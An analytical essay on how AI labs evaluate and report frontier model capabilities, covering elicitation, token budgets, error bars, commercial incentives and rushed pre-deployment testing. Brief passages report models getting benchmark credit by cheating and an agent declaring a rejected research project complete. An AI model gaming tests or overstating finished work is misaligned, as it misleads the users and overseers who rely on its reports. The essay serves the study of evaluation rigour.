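If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On a set of such tasks, a lab that allows one attempt per task would record a score of about 10 percent, while a lab that allows ten and counts the best would record about 65 percent.

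The formula for the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts doesn't work on a benchmark average. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving each task averages 10 percent with one attempt per task and 65 percent with ten. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others also averages 10 percent with one attempt, but extra attempts don't raise its score. A lab has to run the extra attempts to find out which kind of model it has.

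Scoring a model on its best attempt is reasonable if a user could tell which attempt worked. A hacker can launch an attack and see whether it gets in, although failures may set off alarms. But somebody growing a virus from a model's instructions might lose weeks before finding out that the instructions were wrong.

Labs often run a test several times to estimate more precisely how often the model succeeds on a single attempt. Anthropic's SWE-bench scores, for example, are averages over five attempts, so the model gets no credit for its best try.

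Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, because it expected that somebody could easily improve a model that succeeded 10 percent of the time. But in June 2025 AI Lab Watch reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models only one attempt at such tasks.

### Guidance since 2023

By 2023, researchers had good evidence that changes that take little computing can greatly improve a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results on tools, prompts, harnesses, methods of choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount *C* of computing does as well after the change as an unchanged model trained with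 *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the changes that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. The estimates are rough, and many of the gains applied to only one type of task. Still, they suggested that a customer or a thief might get much more out of a model than the lab had in its tests. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed that labs keep a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

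An example protocol from METR (March 2024) sets out what adequate elicitation involves. The lab improves its prompts, harness and fine-tuning on practice tasks, then runs the model on separate test tasks. It should budget at least twice as much for tokens as a person would charge for the work. Somebody should read the failed runs to check that the model, and not the task or the harness, was at fault. Overall, METR considers elicitation adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably improve" the score. A lab can't easily judge this itself, because it doesn't know what another team would think of.

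In a companion experiment, METR (2024) also tried to measure how much improvement was possible, and found less than one might expect from the 2023 review. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With a simple harness, the raw model succeeded 5 percent of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 release 30 percent. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38 percent, but the increase could have been due to chance. Two popular open-source harnesses did worse than METR's simplest one. The agents had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, and their performance levelled off before they reached it. In early 2024, a lab therefore had some reason to believe that a bigger budget would add little once it had fine-tuned a model competently.

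The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) standardised its elicitation experiments in July 2025. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls the work "part science, part craft". Under the paper's checklist, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, fix glaring failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and record both the methods that worked and those that failed. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, since a well-funded group can build an elaborate harness that a novice probably can't.

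A year later, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science included elicitation experiments as a standard step for third-party evaluators. The guidance advises evaluators to grade every model's answers the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings if they want to know the best each model can do. It also warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning the tester tunes the set-up so closely to particular tasks that the score becomes too high.

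### Three understated scores

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch collected several cases where changing the method greatly raised a published score. He called them cherry-picked, because labs disclose too little for a systematic comparison.

Anthropic and METR got very different scores for the same model on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which is plausible, though other differences between the set-ups might have contributed.

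Meta concluded from its own cyber tests that a model was not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman agreed that the model was not dangerous but thought Meta's tests gave no grounds for that conclusion.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt. It later corrected the score to about 0.72 by recalculating the result with several attempts. This is the clearest of the three cases because Google DeepMind changed only how it counted attempts.

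None of these errors is known to have led to the release of a dangerous model. But they show that elicitation can matter more than the differences between models that labs announce at launch.

### What larger token budgets reveal

Most of the recent evidence on token budgets comes from AISI. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests it ran with the security company Irregular. Until about November 2025, larger budgets rarely helped, because models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

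*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six models took five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Ten attempted 71 short hacking challenges, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

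McFadyen and colleagues kept the elicitation simple. Every model had the same type of harness and between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it learned after each answer whether that answer was right.

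| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains should be treated with some caution because they varied widely between models and the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. A run also counted as solved if any of its answers was right, so a model could score higher just by guessing more often. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it wasn't. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get, because someone who needs a model to answer an expert question usually can't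 check the answer. In hacking, though, the model can tell for itself when an attack has worked.

McFadyen and colleagues found only small gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, both tests of software work, because they measured from the top of the range that testers already use, which is 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-bench Pro. AISI's July summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, starts from a lower budget and reports that scores on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Testers therefore lose a good deal by stopping at 1 million tokens but very little by stopping at the top of the current range. Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro also limit the gain there, since a model can't pass them on any budget.

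The effect on cyber tests was much larger. AISI estimated the models' time horizons at an 80 percent chance of success, a stricter threshold than the 50 percent METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

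A fixed token budget affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a person would need to do it. AISI found this relationship across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million cuts off many of the longer tasks without affecting the shorter ones. The test's budget therefore causes part of what looks like a limit on the model's ability.

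Testing with a small token budget also understates progress. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. For models released over the previous year, AISI estimated that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reported doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. A horizon that doubled every 80 days would grow about 24-fold in a year, while one that doubled every 45 days would grow about 280-fold. Neither trend is likely to hold exactly, but a lab that plans its safeguards around the slower one could be unprepared within months.

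### When more tokens don't help

HealthBench is the clearest exception. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, which it can't do when giving medical advice. The models scored about 14 points higher when graded on the best of several answers rather than the first, so allowing more attempts can raise scores even when a larger token budget doesn't.

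A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report by national AI institutes on a joint exercise, gives an example. One model hit the token limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but a much higher limit barely raised its success rate. The model may have been spending its tokens on approaches that didn't work.

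Other models stop too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that worked on research projects for days but spent less than half of their token budgets. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. On another benchmark, testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. A system card could therefore report a large test budget even though the model used only a fraction of it.

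The effect of the harness also depends on the time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, compared OpenAI's models in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and a general one called Terminus-2. The models did much better in Codex within the normal time limits. With up to 32 times as long, most of the difference disappeared, so Terminus-2 had mainly been slower. Most of the remaining failures were not timeouts, which suggests that the models couldn't do those tasks in those set-ups.

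These exceptions don't justify small budgets. A tester can check whether the budget matters by plotting the score against tokens used. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. If the curve is flat, more tokens probably won't help with that harness, though a better harness still might. On AISI's cyber tasks, the score rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern, with no plateau, for seven models on two simulated networks.

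### What the labs report

McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 system cards, launch posts, benchmark papers and leaderboards to find typical budgets. Forty-two gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 34 didn't give the number of attempts the model made at each task. This agrees with the audit by Angulo and colleagues, in which only 13 percent of documents fully reported elicitation.

The three largest labs disclose token limits less often than the list's sources do overall. Only one of the list's 23 entries for system cards and launch posts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI includes a token limit, with each benchmark counted as a separate entry. Many of the sources that did include one came from outside evaluators, especially Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own mathematics tests.

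The exception among the labs was Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which disclosed a limit of 1 million tokens per task on Terminal-Bench. That limit is at the bottom of the range in which AISI saw large gains, so the score may have understated what the model can do, unless Anthropic counted tokens differently. Readers can at least raise this question because the limit was disclosed. All four of Anthropic's entries for Terminal-Bench also mention the time limits and the number of runs, while the two from OpenAI and the one from Google DeepMind mention neither.

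McFadyen and colleagues drew many of these entries from launch posts, and a system card may contain more. The list also stops in May 2026, so it can't show whether labs responded to the study itself. But METR had given its advice on token budgets two years earlier, and AISI had asked testers in March to disclose their limits, noting that some organisations already did.

Labs do know that extra computing raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's 2026 safety report and Anthropic's Mythos Preview launch as evidence for this. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made the case at a 2026 machine-learning conference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argued that a single score hides trends that matter for safety. He proposed that testers plot performance against computing, and that labs update their policies on severe risks to allow for users with large budgets. In July,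 AISI wrote that "leading providers" were supporting better evaluation and reporting, but it didn't name them or say what they had changed.

Labs have acknowledged that token budgets affect test scores, and at least some have measured the effect, but few had reported the token limits they used by the spring of 2026. Their record on multiple attempts is mixed. Google DeepMind recalculated a score to allow for them, while Anthropic dropped its plan to allow ten. Labs have gone furthest in accounting for safeguards. Anthropic, for example, reported biology scores from a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training.

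### Effort on advertised and dangerous abilities

Depending on the test, a high score can help sell a model or lead to costly safeguards, so a lab has a reason to put more work into elicitation on the tests it advertises. There is some evidence that labs do this.

Anthropic built a multi-model system for Opus 4.6 that raised its BrowseComp score by almost three points. Simula found that some of Anthropic's later benchmark results relied on internal software or very large computing budgets. In tests of dangerous abilities, by contrast, AI Lab Watch found labs allowing models only one attempt at AI research tasks, and METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model.

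This comparison is somewhat unfair. The weak results for dangerous abilities date from 2025 and the impressive benchmark efforts from 2026, so labs may have improved their safety tests since then. Labs also take some steps for dangerous-capability tests that they don't need for advertised ones, such as removing safeguards. OpenAI's repair of SWE-bench shows that a lab will sometimes correct an understated score out of concern about risk, though the repair also doubled a figure that OpenAI could advertise.

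Poor elicitation is riskiest for a model just below a threshold, because underestimating a model's score by a few points matters little once a lab already treats it as dangerous. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, at an average cost of about $10 a run. A lab that stopped testing at 2 million tokens could release the model with weaker safeguards than its own policy requires.

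To avoid this, AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which spending more tokens no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. Labs could report the same check whenever they cite a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. If they also reported the token budget and number of attempts with every score, readers could see whether labs had put as much effort into the tests for dangerous abilities as into the tests on the product page.

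## Error bars: a cheap correction as a test case

Checking benchmark tasks by hand takes thousands of reviews, and a larger token budget costs money on every run, so expense is a plausible reason for some of the delays so far. Error bars are a good test of that explanation because a lab can calculate them in seconds from results it already has. If cost were the main obstacle, nearly all labs should have adopted them early.

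### Advice from inside a lab

Miller (2024) set out the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* while working at Anthropic. Miller complained that companies print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, so a pass rate *p* on *n* questions has the usual standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller wants labs to print the standard error and the number of questions beside every result.

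An invented example in the paper compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought looks better because it wins two of three tests, but its leads on those two, a coding test and a multilingual test, could be due to chance. The coding test has only 164 questions, and the interval for the 3.1-point difference runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1-point lead for Galleon. Only Galleon's 2.5-point lead on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions is too large to attribute to chance.

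The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for models tending to get related questions right or wrong together. MGSM, a test of school arithmetic, asks the same 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller analysed Anthropic models' results on it, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. Clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test.

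### A six-point gain on 500 tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and in the six months before OpenAI's audit the best score on it rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The formula gives standard errors of 1.94 and 1.76 points. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.94² + 1.76²) = 2.62 points

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 5.1 points. The 6.0-point gain is therefore just large enough to distinguish from chance, but a four-point gain would not have been.

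This calculation treats the two models as if each had taken its own random set of 500 tasks. In fact they took the same test, and some tasks are hard for every model. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each task, so the tasks that both models passed or both failed add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Suppose the newer model solved *b* tasks that the older one failed, and failed *c* tasks that the older one solved. The standard error of the difference, as a share of the *n* tasks, is then

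√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

If *b* is 50 and *c* is 20, the newer model is still 30 tasks, or six points, ahead. But the margin of error shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.2, and the gain is now clear. The models disagree on 70 tasks, whereas two models with unrelated results would disagree on about 173.

Pairing requires the results for each task, but labs usually publish only totals. Miller suggests also publishing the correlation between two models' scores, which would let readers calculate the paired margin.

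The totals also don't show how many times the labs ran the test. Each task in Verified is worth 0.2 points, so a single run of all 500 tasks can't produce a score of 74.9 or 80.9. The labs must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks. Averaging reduces the luck in how a model answers a given question, but not the luck in which questions the benchmark contains. In one of Miller's worked cases, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, five runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a little over half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

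Clustering may instead widen the margin of error here, because the Verified tasks come from only 12 software projects, and a model that has learned one project's conventions has an advantage on every task from it.

### Researchers skip them too

Like labs, most researchers who publish benchmarks leave out intervals. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. They selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and 29 specialists read them. Only 16.0 percent of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

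The exact figure is uncertain because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. It is also a baseline, since nearly all of these papers were written before Miller's came out. But their researchers had much less to gain than a lab from making one company's model look best, so habit probably explains much of the omission.

The review also gives a better reason to be wary of intervals. Miller's method treats the questions as a random sample, but only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part. If a benchmark's makers chose questions for convenience, readers can infer little from the interval about the wider skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. A lab could fairly argue that a precise-looking margin would give readers false confidence. But a bare score looks even more precise, so the same objection applies to it more strongly.

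Error bars also don't account for a test's other faults. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39 percent on newer software flaws, a gap that no margin of error around the first score would have covered.

### What the labs print

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra opens with three benchmark results: 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. It gives no interval or number of runs for any of them. At 100 percent, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. By a standard rule of thumb, a model that passes all *n* tasks may still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 5 percent for a test of 60 tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI made a related point about its safety tests, revising the Astra system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability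 across settings.

Google does more to reduce the noise in its scores than to report what remains. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* says the company averages several trials on smaller benchmarks "to reduce variance". The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, has a column for notes and one for each model, but none for uncertainty. The methods are on a separate web page. Google has frequent chances to add an uncertainty column, since Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists ten Gemini cards dated between July and early November 2026.

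Anthropic partly follows its own employee's advice. It averages its SWE-bench scores over five attempts and calculates error bars. The summary at the front of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card compares the new model with earlier Claude models more than fifteen times. Anthropic mentions chance in only one of those comparisons, where it notes that the new model's slightly lower score on factual questions is "within error bars". The summary gives no intervals, although several other differences are also small. For example, Anthropic describes the model as "a slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and reports that it expresses distress "slightly less often" in training than other recent models.

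Anthropic uses the four-page summary to tell readers which differences matter, and a few words such as "within error bars" would fit there even though most statistics belong in the technical sections. The summary uses the phrase once, where it softens an unfavourable result. Anthropic doesn't seem to reserve it for such results, since it reported the slight regression in behaviour without a similar qualification.

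Anthropic also left out confidence intervals in a more serious setting. In spring 2025, about six months after Miller's paper, Google DeepMind reported them for its virology test and Anthropic did not. STREAM made reporting uncertainty one of its criteria that August.

### Reading a launch chart without intervals

Customers are more likely to see the launch chart than the technical sections of a card. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports the scores from the chart for Anthropic's November models as plain numbers. Some gaps between scores are small enough that whether they exceed the margin of error depends on how many tasks the benchmark has. The last column below gives the number of tasks at which each gap would just exceed the 95 percent margin, assuming that every score is a pass rate from one run and that the samples are independent.

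| Test | Leader | Runner-up | Gap (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2, 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% | 6.3 | about 480 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | 4.4 | about 870 |
| Business automation | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Fable 5.2, 51.4% | 2.5 | about 3,060 |

Pairing, repeated runs or partial credit would usually lower these numbers. But a tester who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of the same size would need about twice as many tasks. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before running a test, to check whether the benchmark has enough tasks.

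Small gaps can still add up to good evidence. According to Franzen, one of the two new Claude models leads on 13 of the chart's 15 lines. If two models were equally good, one or the other would win at least 13 of 15 independent tests less than 1 percent of the time. The chart is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because Anthropic chose the tests, two of the lines score the same test in different ways, and several have no result for Gemini 4 Carbon. Even so, the overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual gaps.

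A chart with many comparisons is also more likely to show a lead that isn't real. If a reader checks 15 independent comparisons between equally good models and allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54 percent. When *evalci* (2026) corrected for this in a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

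Intervals would also help customers decide what to buy. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode at its highest effort setting, which cost an average of $44.70 a task, than at the cheaper setting below it. Without a margin of error, a customer can't tell whether the extra effort made the results worse or the two settings were about equally good. A margin of error wouldn't make every comparison fair, though. Fable's FrontierCode score came from its second-highest effort setting, while Carbon ran at medium effort.

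### The costs that remain

Repeated runs are the expensive part of this correction. Running a benchmark five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and calculating the standard error of the average adds almost nothing to that cost. Anthropic and Google already run some benchmarks several times, so they have the data they need for error bars on those results.

Labs also have the software. Miller noted in 2024 that OpenAI's public evaluation framework estimated standard errors and that Inspect, another framework, had a built-in command for them. *evalci* describes a library that works from the table of results a harness already produces, takes under five minutes to install and needs no specialised hardware. Meta showed that a lab can report error bars across a long report when it published simple confidence intervals for many of its Llama 3 results in 2024. Miller thought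 that some of these were too narrow and others too wide, but readers still learned more from them than they would have from bare scores.

Comparisons with rivals take more work. Anthropic can't pair a rival's published score with its own unless the rival publishes results for each task or Anthropic runs the rival's model itself. It could still calculate the wider, unpaired margin from the two pass rates and the number of tasks, and it could use the paired margin when comparing its own models. Clustering and partial credit require some statistical judgement, but Anthropic employs the person who wrote the standard advice, so it should be able to handle them.

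The expense of testing therefore can't explain why these headline results lack intervals. It may still explain why labs are slow to do expensive work, such as auditing thousands of tasks or having experts grade hundreds of answers. Labs may also calculate more intervals than they publish, in which case the delay is in reporting uncertainty rather than measuring it. One likely cause is habit, since few researchers report uncertainty themselves. Another is that an interval can show that an advertised lead could be a tie.

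## Why a lab may leave a known correction unused

Critics often blame commercial interest for the slow uptake of evaluation findings in general, not only for missing error bars. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues wrote for the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 110 critical studies of benchmarks. It cites an earlier paper's complaint of an "incentive mismatch" between evaluating models well and publishing new ones.

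Besides having a commercial interest in leaving a correction unused, labs may be short of time or money, unable to publish what they know, or unconvinced by the research. These explanations predict different patterns of delay. If commercial interest is the main cause, labs would be quick to make the corrections that help them and slow to make the rest. If time and money matter most, labs would start with the corrections that require the least of both. If secrecy matters most, the gaps between research and practice would be largest in biology and cybersecurity.

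### Commercial interest

A correction can help or hurt a lab, depending on whether it raises or lowers the score and whether the test measures an ability the lab advertises or a dangerous one.

| Correction | Usual effect on the score | Advertised ability | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove leaked questions | Lowers it | Hurts the lab | Helps |
| Fail answers the model got by cheating | Lowers it | Hurts | Helps |
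| Fix tests that accept bad work | Lowers it | Hurts | Helps |
| Fix tests that reject good work | Raises it | Helps | Hurts |
| Allow more attempts, more tokens or better tools | Raises it | Helps | Hurts |
| Add error bars | None | Hurts the leader, helps the runner-up | Hurts just below a threshold, helps just above it |

Some of what labs have done fits this table. OpenAI fixed the unfair tests in SWE-bench within a year, which doubled GPT-4o's score. It paid much less attention to tests that pass incorrect solutions. Charts in model launch announcements still lack error bars.

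*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, written by Chan in July 2024, gives an older example. OpenAI had studied whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack, and divided the work into five parts, from thinking of a threat to releasing it. Experts who used GPT-4 did better on all five, and Chan says the combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI tested each part separately, held each to a standard five times stricter than usual, and reported no significant effect. The stricter standard is a normal precaution against false alarms when testing five unrelated questions. Chan objects that the five parts belonged to a single task, so OpenAI should have added them together.

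A launch chart with 15 comparisons needs the statistical correction used in OpenAI's biology study much more than that study did, but labs don't apply it to launch charts. The correction weakened a finding of danger in the biology study, whereas on a launch chart it would weaken the lab's advertised leads. This is only one study, though, and OpenAI's statisticians may have made a cautious choice that happened to suit the company. Chan also warns that exaggerated claims needn't be deliberate, since it is hard to know how well a model performs.

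Nobody has to plan a bias like this, because people naturally look for faults when a score disappoints them. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president whose teams helped build SWE-bench Verified, described the 2026 audit in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. Staff took the problems that no model was solving and asked whether the problem or the model was to blame. That kind of search finds tests that reject good work and mostly misses tests that accept bad work. (GPT-5.2's suspicious successes also played a part.)

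Other decisions went against the lab's interest. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, its GPT-5.2 was at 80.0 percent, within a point of the best score. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Latent Space pointed out that even Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's models on that benchmark.

The main results table in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains three more cases:

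- On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic printed 80.8 percent, slightly below the previous model's 80.9. It had got 81.4 percent with a longer prompt.
- On MCP-Atlas, it printed 59.5 percent, which put the model third. At a lower effort setting the model had scored 62.7 percent, enough for first place.
- On Terminal-Bench, it credited OpenAI's model with 64.7 percent, the score in OpenAI's own harness, against 65.4 for Opus 4.6. In the harness that Anthropic used for its own model, OpenAI's had scored only 57.5, so Anthropic could have advertised a lead of almost eight points.

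The less flattering choice appeared prominently each time, and the alternative went in a footnote or the text. For dangerous abilities, Anthropic similarly used the highest score that any version of the model had reached during training. It also disclosed that an experimental harness had more than doubled the model's performance on one test of AI research.

The last column of the table may also be too simple. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can be good publicity, because a model that could help a hacker is evidently capable. Leicht adds that such results hardly ever affected a release. If so, labs had little reason to hide them. But Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, and labs have since attached expensive safeguards to some results, as OpenAI did when GPT-6 Astra reached its Critical threshold. A lab now has more to lose from a high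 score than it did then, though it may still gain publicity.

Commercial interest therefore explains the launch charts fairly well. It explains the details of the cards much less well, because labs quite often publish embarrassing figures there.

### A benchmark that everybody reports

A lab may want to drop a bad benchmark but hesitate to be the first to do so. Suppose labs A and B both report a benchmark that no longer measures anything useful. The numbers below are the value of a launch to each lab on an invented scale, with A's value first.

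| | B keeps the benchmark | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the benchmark** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **A drops it** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both labs drop the benchmark, they compete on a better test and customers trust the results more, so each lab gets a payoff of 4. If A drops it alone, customers see a blank next to B's score and suspect that A scored badly. A's payoff then falls to 0, from the 2 it gets when both labs keep the benchmark. B is in the same position, so both labs keep the benchmark even though neither wants it.

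A's decision depends on what it expects B to do. If B will drop the benchmark with probability *q*, A can expect 4*q* from dropping it and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from keeping it. Dropping it is the better choice for A only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If B announced that it would drop the benchmark, and A believed it, that could be enough to persuade A to drop it too.

The problem is harder if a lab can win many of its rival's customers by being the only one to keep the benchmark. If that payoff is 5 instead of 3, keeping the benchmark is better for A whatever B does. Announcements won't help then, because each lab would want to break its word. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, had a similar worry about AI development in general. On leaving the company, he wrote of a "really bad equilibrium" in which even a responsible lab has to hurry because others can cut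 corners (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI did drop SWE-bench Verified alone, and Anthropic went on reporting it for months. The leading models were all close to 80 percent by then, and OpenAI had already been publishing scores on SWE-bench Pro, so omitting the Verified score did it little harm. If the payoff from dropping the benchmark alone is 1.5 in the original example instead of 0, A needs only a one-in-three chance that B will follow to make dropping it worthwhile. Labs are therefore likely to abandon a shared benchmark mainly once it has stopped separating their models, which may be long after researchers have shown what is wrong with it.

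Glaese also said in the Latent Space interview, however, that there is "a lot of value" in benchmarks that run quickly without people and let the whole industry compare results. The need for comparable results can also keep a test's settings fixed. Anthropic left Terminal-Bench's time limits unchanged for Opus 4.6 to stay faithful to the benchmark's specification, although longer limits might have shown more of what the model could do.

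Keeping scores comparable is a sensible reason to continue publishing the standard figure, but a lab can also publish a corrected one beside it, as OpenAI already does for answer length on HealthBench. A lab can add an error bar or a warning about broken tasks without affecting comparison at all.

### Days before a launch

Outside testers often get a new model very late. miclchen compiled the figures below for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with Claude's help and checked some of them by hand. They cover only launches for which somebody disclosed the testing time, so they may not be typical.

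| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for testing most serious risks. None of these testers had that long, though METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

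Testers used to get more time. GPT-4 had six months of testing, but some testers had only days with o3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. METR had about three weeks with o3. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers were still complaining of getting days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they couldn't run large experiments.

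Short deadlines can rule out a correction before anyone considers its merits. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anybody can download and retrain, it asked METR to review its tests of what a malicious user might train the model to do. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope only if staff could carry it out within 14 business days using data they could obtain.

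The evaluation company Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic's own staff, also short of time, used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it. Anthropic warned in the model's system card that teams under such pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

The time pressure on evaluation teams is probably increasing. OpenAI says its AI agents now produce more than three days' worth of research for every day its human researchers work (Fortune, 2026). If that shortens the time between model releases, evaluation teams will have less time to change their methods.

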